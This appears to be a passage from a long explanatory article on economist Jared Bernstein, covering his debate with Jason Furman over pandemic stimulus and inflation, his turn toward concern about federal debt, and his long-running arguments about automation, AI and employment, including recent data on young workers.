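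The damage lasted after inflation fell. Prices rose by about 20 percent over four years, and the real value of the minimum wage and the child tax credit fell by about as much. Household income, adjusted for inflation, was lower in 2023 than in 2019. Furman blamed an "unwillingness to contend with tradeoffs", particularly the belief that a hot economy would raise real wages by giving workers more bargaining power. He wrote that the hot economy did help workers get bigger raises, but also made it easier for businesses to raise prices.

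### Bernstein's reply

In *No delusions*, published on February 12, Bernstein (2025) agreed that the Rescue Plan had contributed to inflation but denied that he and his colleagues had ignored tradeoffs. They had said openly that the risk of doing too little was greater than the risk of doing too much. They remembered earlier recoveries, such as the one after 2009, in which stimulus was too small and jobs were slow to return. In January 2021 the latest jobs report showed a loss of 140,000 jobs and unemployment stuck at 6.7 percent. Covid deaths were peaking, and the Congressional Budget Office expected GDP to stay below its potential until 2025.

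Politics also made the plan bigger. Democrats had promised stimulus checks to voters in the Georgia runoffs that decided control of the Senate, and after that nobody in the administration could get the checks reduced. Bernstein admitted that some people probably got more than they needed, "but Ketanji Brown Jackson is on the Supreme Court". This admission weakens his economic defense of the plan, because the amount promised to win an election is unlikely to match the shortfall in GDP.

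He argued mainly that inflation would have surged anyway because of a supply shock, a sudden loss of capacity to produce or deliver goods. Covid shut chip factories in Malaysia and elsewhere, and North American car plants then closed for weeks because they had no chips. He also argued that total demand was weaker than the boom in goods implied, because services, which make up about two-thirds of consumer spending, were still in a deep slump.

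Bernstein estimated that inflation would have peaked perhaps 1 to 2 points lower without the Rescue Plan, and at about 7.5 to 8 percent with Furman's $650 billion version. He doubted that voters would have noticed the difference. In *Econo-cops...and Robbers*, Bernstein (2026) later attributed two of the seven points of the inflation spike to excessive fiscal policy. That is the top of his earlier range, though "fiscal policy" may also cover the relief passed under Trump. Furman's essay gives no comparable estimate, so it is hard to say exactly how much he and Bernstein disagree.

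### How much of the inflation came from demand?

Bernstein cited Bernanke and Blanchard in his support. Their model has equations for wages, prices and what people expect inflation to be. In its simplest form, the price equation is

p = w + z

where p is the price level and w is the wage level (both in logarithms), and z is everything else that moves prices, such as oil or a shortage of cars. They estimated how these had moved together from 1990 to the start of the pandemic, then used the results to simulate the effects of the later shocks, according to NBER's *Unpacking the Causes of Pandemic-Era Inflation in the US*. Most of the early inflation came from z. Tight labor markets contributed little at first, although their effects lasted longer and became more important with time.

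This is good evidence against a simple wage-price spiral, which some critics of the Rescue Plan, including Blanchard, had feared. But z also includes some effects of demand. If the government sends out checks and people bid up the price of a fixed number of used cars, the increase goes into z. Bernanke and Blanchard say that commodity prices partly reflected strong overall demand, and that shortages came from demand exceeding limited supply. Their results are compatible with much of Furman's account, and Bernstein was wrong to treat them as settling the matter.

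Inflation abroad supports Bernstein more clearly. Blanchard and Bernanke (2024), in *An Analysis of Pandemic-Era Inflation in 11 Economies*, worked with ten central banks and found that supply disruptions and food and energy prices were the main causes almost everywhere, including in countries with much smaller stimulus packages. But other countries had a worse energy shock. Furman pointed out that natural gas peaked at about $100 per million British thermal units in Europe and $10 in the United States. If American inflation rose about as much despite a smaller energy shock, something else, probably demand, was pushing it up.

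Then inflation fell without a recession. It was down to 4 percent by May 2023, according to the Associated Press' *Senate just barely confirms Bernstein as Biden’s economic adviser* (2023), and Furman describes it as mostly under control by mid-2024. Unemployment was still about 4 percent in December 2024. Bernstein noted that Furman and others had predicted that bringing inflation down would require much higher unemployment. Because inflation fell without it, the decline looks more like the end of a series of shocks than the cooling of an overheated labor market.

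Another possible explanation is that weaker demand lowered inflation without much unemployment, because firms could cut vacancies before laying anyone off. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply from March 2022, and employers had an unusual number of unfilled jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the peak at 1.9 vacancies for each unemployed person, up from less than 1.0 a year earlier. The council's posts in 2023 gave repaired supply chains the central role, but the council was part of the White House and so hardly neutral.

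Bernstein is probably right that inflation would have been high under any realistic plan, and Furman is probably right that this one was too big. The plan's effect on peak inflation also understates its effect on the prices people paid. If it added 1 to 2 points of inflation for two years, it left prices 2 to 4 percent higher. Prices rose about 20 percent over the four years, 12 points more than they would have with ordinary inflation of 2 percent a year, so the plan would explain between a sixth and a third of the excess. Even that share would matter to a household whose pay had not kept up.

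### What the faster recovery was worth

Bernstein responded that the extra overheating had produced "a lot more growth". Furman doubted it. The recovery had started in mid-2020, and GDP was already growing at a 5.6 percent rate in the first quarter of 2021, before much of the money could have had any effect. Compared with pre-pandemic forecasts, the American recovery was about average for a rich country. But neither of them estimated how many fewer jobs there would have been under a $650 billion plan, which is needed to judge the argument.

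They also disagreed about wages. Furman found that real wages grew more slowly from 2020 to 2024 than from 2014 to 2019 at every pay level. Rapid gains for low-paid workers began when unemployment was about 6 percent and shrank when it fell below 4 percent in 2022, the reverse of what Bernstein's theory predicts.

Bernstein objected that Furman was comparing the end of a long expansion with the aftermath of a pandemic. He also questioned the wage series, but admitted he could be wrong about it. His preferred measure, which he called "one of the more favorable" series, was the pay of blue-collar and non-managerial workers, and it was above both its 2019 peak and its earlier trend. Baker's figures for 2019 to 2023 show large gains for the lowest-paid workers and much smaller ones for those in the middle. Bernstein did not dispute that typical household income was slightly lower in 2023 than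 in 2019, or that this contributed to discontent.

### Industrial policy and permits

The two economists were closer on industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries. Furman thought the subsidies for computer chips were worth their cost on national security grounds, and that Biden could have done little more on climate given the politics. But he denied that manufacturing had revived. Factory construction had more than doubled in five years, but he said output was flat because subsidized plants drove up the cost of materials, labor and borrowing for everyone else. He also cited a study in which a carbon tax of $12 a ton would cut emissions about as much as Biden's whole climate law. Bernstein agreed that a carbon price would be more efficient but said Congress would never pass one, and that the subsidies were still cheap compared with the damage they prevented. He conceded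 that the administration had attached unrelated requirements to some grants, had done too little about permitting, the slow approval of new projects, and had left work unfinished on affordable housing and child care. Furman blamed permitting, among other things, for a 17 percent fall in real infrastructure spending between 2019 and 2024, but Bernstein had data showing a rise.

### After the White House: the national debt

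After leaving office, Bernstein took up his fellowships at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research and the Center for American Progress. He also writes a newsletter on Substack, where he published his reply to Furman.

The largest change in his views concerns federal debt. He had long argued that deficits were less dangerous than most politicians claimed, but in 2025 he declared himself a hawk, as Ma (2025), in *The U.S. debt outlook is so dire*, reported. His earlier confidence depended on the economy growing faster than the interest rate on the debt. The reason is in the formula for debt as a share of GDP:

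next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit

Here r is the average interest rate on the debt, g is the growth rate of GDP before adjusting for inflation, and the primary deficit is the deficit excluding interest payments, as a share of GDP. When g is above r, GDP grows faster than interest adds to the debt, so the government can run a modest primary deficit forever without raising the ratio of debt to GDP.

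Suppose debt is 100 percent of GDP and the primary deficit is 2 percent, which is roughly the American position in 2026. With an interest rate of 3 percent and growth of 5 percent, next year's debt ratio is 100 × 1.03/1.05 + 2, or 100.1 percent, so it is roughly stable. In *Jared Bernstein on Debt* (Krugman 2026), a conversation recorded in August, the economist Paul Krugman put the current interest rate at roughly 4 percent and growth at roughly 3 to 3.5 percent. At those rates, the ratio rises to about 102.7 percent the next year and keeps rising every year after that.

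Krugman's growth figure looks too low. Bernstein said in the same conversation that real growth was about 2 percent, so even with inflation at the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target, nominal growth (g) would be about 4 percent. The debt-to-GDP ratio would then rise by 2 points a year instead of 2.7, but growth would no longer offset any of the deficit, which is what worries Bernstein.

His second reason was political. After his years in government, Bernstein thought neither party cared much about the debt any more. He put most of the blame on the tax cuts passed under George W. Bush and Trump. With Bobby Kogan of the Center for American Progress, he simulated the debt without those cuts, left spending as forecast, and found a path that looked sustainable. The simulation shows that the tax cuts were large enough to account for the problem, but it can't establish that they, rather than spending,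 were the cause, because cutting spending by the same amount would have the same effect. Bernstein also blamed Democrats, who agreed under Obama to make about 80 percent of the Bush cuts permanent.

He does not expect a sudden crisis. He told Krugman that the debt is a "slow burn" that keeps mortgages and car loans expensive, and that Congress only needs to start moving the ratio in the right direction. He would reverse tax cuts for the rich and collect more of the tax people already owe, which he thought could raise $500 billion to $700 billion a year. That would be about 2 percent of GDP, enough to cover the primary deficit in the example. But he wants health care, child care and housing to come first, and he acknowledged that a dollar spent on child care is not available to reduce the debt.

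Some critics find the conversion too convenient. *What The New Fiscal Hawks Often Ignored* observes that each party worries about the debt when the other is in power. Bernstein's public warning did come six months after Biden left office, although he says his views began to change earlier. The Levy Economics Institute's *Congress is Rightly Tired of Budget Boys Crying “Wolf!”* argues that the mathematics of debt has not changed in 15 years. The formula is the same, but the interest rate that goes into it has changed a great deal.

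In an October 2026 essay, Bernstein placed himself between standard economists and populists. He sided with the standard view on sweeping tariffs and the debt, said industrial policy needs limits, and admitted that price controls make him nervous. He also recalled that economists had taught for decades that minimum wages backfire and trade makes everyone better off, until evidence changed most of their minds about both.

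## Bernstein on technology, AI and jobs

Bernstein's view of technology has changed much less than his view of the national debt. Since the 1990s he has argued that weak demand and bad policy hurt American workers more than machines do. For most of that time, his main evidence was slow productivity growth. He reasoned that if machines were replacing people on a large scale, output per hour would be rising fast.

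### Computers and wage inequality

In the 1990s many economists blamed computers for the growing gap between high and low pay. They argued that employers needed more college graduates to use the new technology, and that graduates' pay rose relative to everyone else's because the supply of graduates did not keep up. Bernstein and Lawrence Mishel, his colleague at the Economic Policy Institute, objected that technology had been raising demand for educated workers for decades, including the 1970s, when the pay advantage of a degree shrank. They argued that technology could explain the jump in inequality after 1979 only if its effect had become stronger.

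Mishel and Bernstein (1998), in *Technology and the Wage Structure*, tested this with data on 34 industries over three periods: 1973–79, 1979–89 and 1989–94. They measured how fast each industry changed its mix of workers and how fast it added equipment, computers, and scientists and engineers. With equipment as the only technology, and leaving out the general trend in each period, their equation was

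change in graduates' share of jobs = a + bE + cE (1980s only) + dE (1990s only)

where E is the yearly increase in equipment per worker. If c is positive, each dollar of new equipment brought in more graduates in the 1980s than in the 1970s. Mishel and Bernstein then multiplied these effects by the amount of technology that industries actually added in each period, since lower investment could cancel out a stronger effect per dollar.

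They found that technology did not raise the need for college graduates significantly more in the 1980s or early 1990s than in the 1970s. Its effect on low-paid men was more favorable in the 1980s than before. The only result that fit the computer theory was a more harmful effect on the lowest-paid women in the 1990s. Wage trends were also hard to reconcile with the theory. Between 1989 and 1995, the wages of new college graduates, presumably the workers most comfortable with computers, fell 9.5 percent for men and 7.7 percent for women.

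The test uses only 102 observations for each sex, so it could easily miss a moderate acceleration. Mishel and Bernstein also defined technology narrowly. If better communications let a company move work abroad, they did not count the effect as technological, because the mix of skills needed to do the work stayed the same.

On the narrow question, though, they seem to have been right. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the economists behind the original theory had accepted by 2013 that it failed to explain wages in the 1990s and 2000s. Some had moved on to another technological explanation, that computers took over routine work in the middle of the pay scale.

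Mishel, Bernstein and Schmitt (1997), in *Did Technology Have Any Effect on the Growth of Wage Inequality*, asked how computers could have transformed the wage structure without making the economy noticeably more efficient. Output per hour had grown at a steady 1 percent a year since 1979. Bernstein and Mishel (2001), in *Seven Reasons for Skepticism about the Technology Story of US Wage Inequality*, pointed out that when productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s, overall wage inequality was flat or falling. To explain the earlier rise in inequality, they put more weight on weaker unions and on the federal minimum wage, which lost 30 percent of its real value in the 1980s.

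### Jobs equal output minus productivity

After the Great Recession, the argument moved from wages to technological unemployment, joblessness caused by machines replacing labor faster than new work appears. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had just published *The Second Machine Age*, a book about the labor-saving power of digital technology. Bernstein (2014) called the book compelling in his *New York Times* column *Before blaming the robots, let's get the policy right*, but disagreed that robots were holding back employment.

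Bernstein borrowed a thought experiment from the economist Alan Blinder, in which an adviser to Thomas Jefferson learns that farming, which then employed 90 percent of workers, will one day employ 1.5 percent. The adviser would have predicted mass unemployment and been wrong, because people found other work. But in the 2000s, employment fell behind productivity after the two had grown together for decades.

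To explain the gap, Bernstein used an identity taken from Mishel. Output (Y) equals output per hour times the number of hours worked (L):

Y = (Y/L) × L

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so growth in output is growth in productivity plus growth in hours. Treating hours as jobs and rearranging gives

job growth = output growth − productivity growth

| Period | Output growth | Productivity growth | Job growth |
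|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–2000 | 3.3% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 2000–2007, if output had grown as before | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.2% |

Annual job growth fell by 1.2 percentage points. Slower output growth accounts for 0.9 points of that and faster productivity growth for only 0.3. Bernstein calculated that the country would have had seven million more full-time jobs if output had kept growing at 3.3 percent. He blamed weak demand, which he traced partly to large trade deficits. He wrote that the housing bubble created some jobs, but not enough to offset the slowdown in underlying demand. For the years after 2007, he blamed the recession and austerity.

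The identity is true by definition, so it can't show why output growth slowed. If machines put enough people out of work, those people would spend less, and the resulting slowdown would look like weak demand. Bernstein replied that business investment, including in robots, had slowed in the 2000s, which is a good answer. He also asked why anyone would adopt technology that reduced both jobs and growth for a whole business cycle. That is less convincing, because a company buys a machine to lower its own costs, whatever happens to total spending.

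Bernstein wrote that predictions of mass technological unemployment had "been wrong for centuries", but "that doesn't mean they're wrong now". He advised ending the unemployment that bad policy had caused, and then assessing what effect robots were having.

In an essay for The American Prospect from his years at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, Bernstein challenged those who feared robots to explain why productivity growth was slowing. He also relied on research by the economist David Autor, who sorted work into routine, manual and abstract tasks. Computers replaced people in routine tasks but mostly made them more productive in abstract ones, such as statistical analysis and nuanced communication.

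### Trade, robots and self-checkout

By October 2019 automation had come up in almost every Democratic presidential debate, largely because of the entrepreneur Andrew Yang. Bernstein and Baker argued in their *Washington Post* column that machines could hardly be eliminating jobs on a large scale, since productivity had grown just over 1 percent a year since 2005 and unemployment was at a 50-year low.

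They attributed the loss of factory jobs to trade. Manufacturing employment had stayed near 17 million from 1970 to 2000, even as factories automated. Then imports from low-wage countries surged, the trade deficit widened by 2.4 percent of GDP, and 3.4 million factory jobs, a fifth of the total, disappeared between 2000 and 2007. Manufacturing began adding jobs again after 2010, once the deficit had stabilized.

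This timing is decent evidence that trade caused the factory job losses, but the productivity figure adds nothing to it. The figure starts in 2005, and most of the losses came earlier, when by Bernstein and Baker's own account productivity was growing at almost 3 percent a year. The productivity test therefore doesn't rule out automation as the cause in those years. Bernstein and Baker had to rely instead on the economist Susan Houseman, who found no technological shock large enough to remove 20 to 30 percent of factory jobs within a decade.

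The best evidence against Bernstein comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University. In 2017 they compared local labor markets and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. Mishel and Bivens replied in *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017) that the effect was small and that extending it from local areas to the whole country required unrealistic assumptions. These objections to the national estimate are reasonable, but they do not justify the subtitle's claim that there is no evidence of automation causing joblessness or inequality.

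Acemoglu and Restrepo later calculated that 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 came from falling relative pay among workers whose routine tasks machines took over, according to Axios' *How automation led to stagnant wages and inequality* (2021). Mishel and Bernstein's 1998 result doesn't refute this, because they tested whether technology was raising the demand for skill faster than before, while Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at which groups of workers had lost tasks to machines.

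This research also shows a weakness in the productivity test. Acemoglu's example, in Dizikes (2022), *New data suggest most of the growth in the wage gap*, is the self-checkout machine, which takes work from cashiers without changing productivity much. If a lot of automation is like this, it could hold down pay for decades without causing a productivity boom. The test is more reliable for jobs because, by Bernstein's identity, an economy with steady output growth and slow productivity growth must be adding work, even if cashiers are losing it.

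### AI at the White House

At an event in July 2023, a month after the Senate confirmed him, Bernstein said that "nobody knows" how AI will affect productivity, "even the most renowned experts". According to Semafor's *Biden's economic adviser says people only care if AI displaces white-collar workers* (2023), he thought AI could replace workers in some areas and help them in others. He was also irritated that people who had been unconcerned about the loss of blue-collar jobs became alarmed when office jobs were at risk.

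In the AI chapter of its *Economic Report of the President* (2024), the council rated occupations by how much of the work AI might be able to do and how well a worker has to perform it. It assumed that AI would assist people in exposed jobs with high performance requirements and could replace them where the requirements were low, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. About 20 percent of American workers were in highly exposed occupations, and about half of those had low requirements, according to Fox Business' *10% of US workers in roles with high exposure to AI*. CNN's Egan reported in *10% of US workers are in jobs most exposed to artificial intelligence* that less educated and lower-paid workers were especially exposed.

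The 10 percent figure measures how many people hold vulnerable jobs, not how many will lose them. It also depends on AI being worse at demanding versions of a task than at easy ones, an assumption that was sensible in early 2024 but becomes less safe as the models improve. The council published further results that July in *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which built on research into how earlier technologies had helped some occupations and replaced others.

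### The case for calm, and for insurance

By May 2026 technology executives were predicting double-digit unemployment. In *AI and Jobs*, an essay in his newsletter, Bernstein sided with the economists who saw "only weak correlations at best" between the use of AI at work and weak hiring or high unemployment. He argued that since productivity and employment had both risen over the long run, demand must have grown enough to absorb the workers displaced by machines.

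He also cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century British economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal, because they made steam power cheaper and industry used far more of it. Similarly, if AI helps software engineers produce more, customers might want much more software.

Whether that happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If AI halves the hours needed to write a program, engineers keep their jobs only if customers order at least twice as many programs. In farming, demand for food did not grow enough to keep 90 percent of workers on the land. Farm workers were eventually fine because there was other work that machines could not yet do. The historical argument therefore depends on people staying better than machines at something employers will pay for, and AI might be able to do many of the new jobs too. Bernstein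 acknowledged that "this time might be different" and expected many workers to lose their jobs.

He was more interested in why Americans feared AI more than people in other rich countries did. His main answer was that American workers "operate without a net". American unemployment benefits and social programs are thin, and people have less reason to fear a new technology when they expect the government to cushion a job loss. He added that share prices rise when American executives talk about layoffs, that AI companies spend heavily on politics, that many families already struggle to pay their bills, and that nobody could trust the Trump administration to protect workers.

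Bernstein wanted Democrats to offer what he called an AI insurance program. It would include better unemployment insurance, training in skills that AI makes more valuable, and perhaps wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job. If displacement proved extensive and lasting, he would consider public jobs programs. His proposal departs from the position of his old institute, the Economic Policy Institute, which said in 2024 that very little AI-specific labor policy would do much for workers and that governments should strengthen workers' bargaining power in general.

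The public jobs Bernstein had in mind were in health care, child care, human services, music and literature. He said in May 2026 that no AI agent could realistically do this work. He thought the AI-written books he had seen were terrible, but one reader's opinion of them is a poor basis for employment policy. The case for hiring more child care workers doesn't depend on that opinion, since families were short of affordable care long before AI.

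### What has happened to young workers

Brynjolfsson, whose book Bernstein answered in 2014, now has much better data. With his Stanford colleagues Chandar and Chen, he studies payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for employers, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. In November 2025, their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for changes at each firm.

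In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) switched to a simpler comparison. Since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment of this age group had fallen about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and risen about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). On the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The earlier 16 percent figure used a different measure, so it is not directly comparable.

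Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew about 6 percent. Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than laying them off. The declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it to help with their own work. SIEPR, Bernstein's institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

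Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, partly predates ChatGPT, and is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, adds that the estimates adjusted for changes at each firm now depend more on how the calculation is set up. But higher interest rates, the most popular alternative explanation, don't fit well, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Bernstein's "weak correlations" fairly described the whole workforce in May 2026, but it understated the evidence on people in their early twenties, some of which had been public for months.

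In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found less cause for alarm. They used the government's monthly household survey to look at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among them did not rise significantly compared with previous summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

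Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a restaurant manager lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Bernstein expects this kind of adjustment, though the graduate may earn much less. Fairlie and Wu exclude anyone enrolled in school, so they would miss people who went to graduate school because they couldn't find work.

Furman, his opponent in the inflation dispute, is more worried. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, warned in November against "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" and pointed to the Stanford results. He was answering critics of his remark that he would now choose AI over 20 staff members at the Council of Economic Advisers. The council had about 35 people when he ran it, and he thinks about ten could now do most of that work with AI. His first job there was writing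 memos and tracking economic data. He estimated that AI could do 95 percent of it, while the chair's meetings and testimony still need a person.

Furman did not name Bernstein, who had acknowledged the risk of displacement and proposed policies to address it. But Furman's example challenges Bernstein's earlier argument. According to the *American Prospect* essay, analyzing statistics and explaining them clearly were among the abstract tasks in which computers helped skilled workers instead of replacing them.

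### Does the productivity test still favor him?

Bernstein had told believers in the robot story to look for faster productivity growth, and he can no longer point to slow growth as evidence against it. In *Capitalism's Failure to Deliver and the Rise of Pitchfork Economics* (September 2026), he noted some optimism that productivity growth was accelerating. Two months later, in *Populism Needs Growth And Growth Needs Populism*, Bernstein (2026) compared three recent three-year periods and wrote that the current one stood out for its productivity growth.

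Fast productivity growth does not prove them right, however. Mass replacement of workers would raise output per hour, but so would giving better tools to workers who keep their jobs. In the late 1990s, productivity grew fast while unemployment was very low. In Bernstein's identity, the effect on jobs depends on whether output keeps up, and so far it has. In the same November post, he described solid GDP growth, strong consumer spending and low unemployment.

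So the evidence on total employment still favors him, but for a different reason than in 2014 or 2019. Low productivity growth suggested then that machines were not replacing many people, whereas his case now depends on demand growing fast enough to make up for the work they replace. If productivity growth rises from 1 percent a year to 3, output has to grow 3 percent a year just to keep total hours of work from falling, and faster to employ a growing workforce. Bernstein lists a possible AI bubble among the threats to that growth. If the bubble burst while companies kept using AI, output growth could fall below productivity growth, and jobs would disappear.

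His test is also too coarse to detect the losses that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. These workers are a small part of the labor force, so their losses can continue for years while national employment grows.
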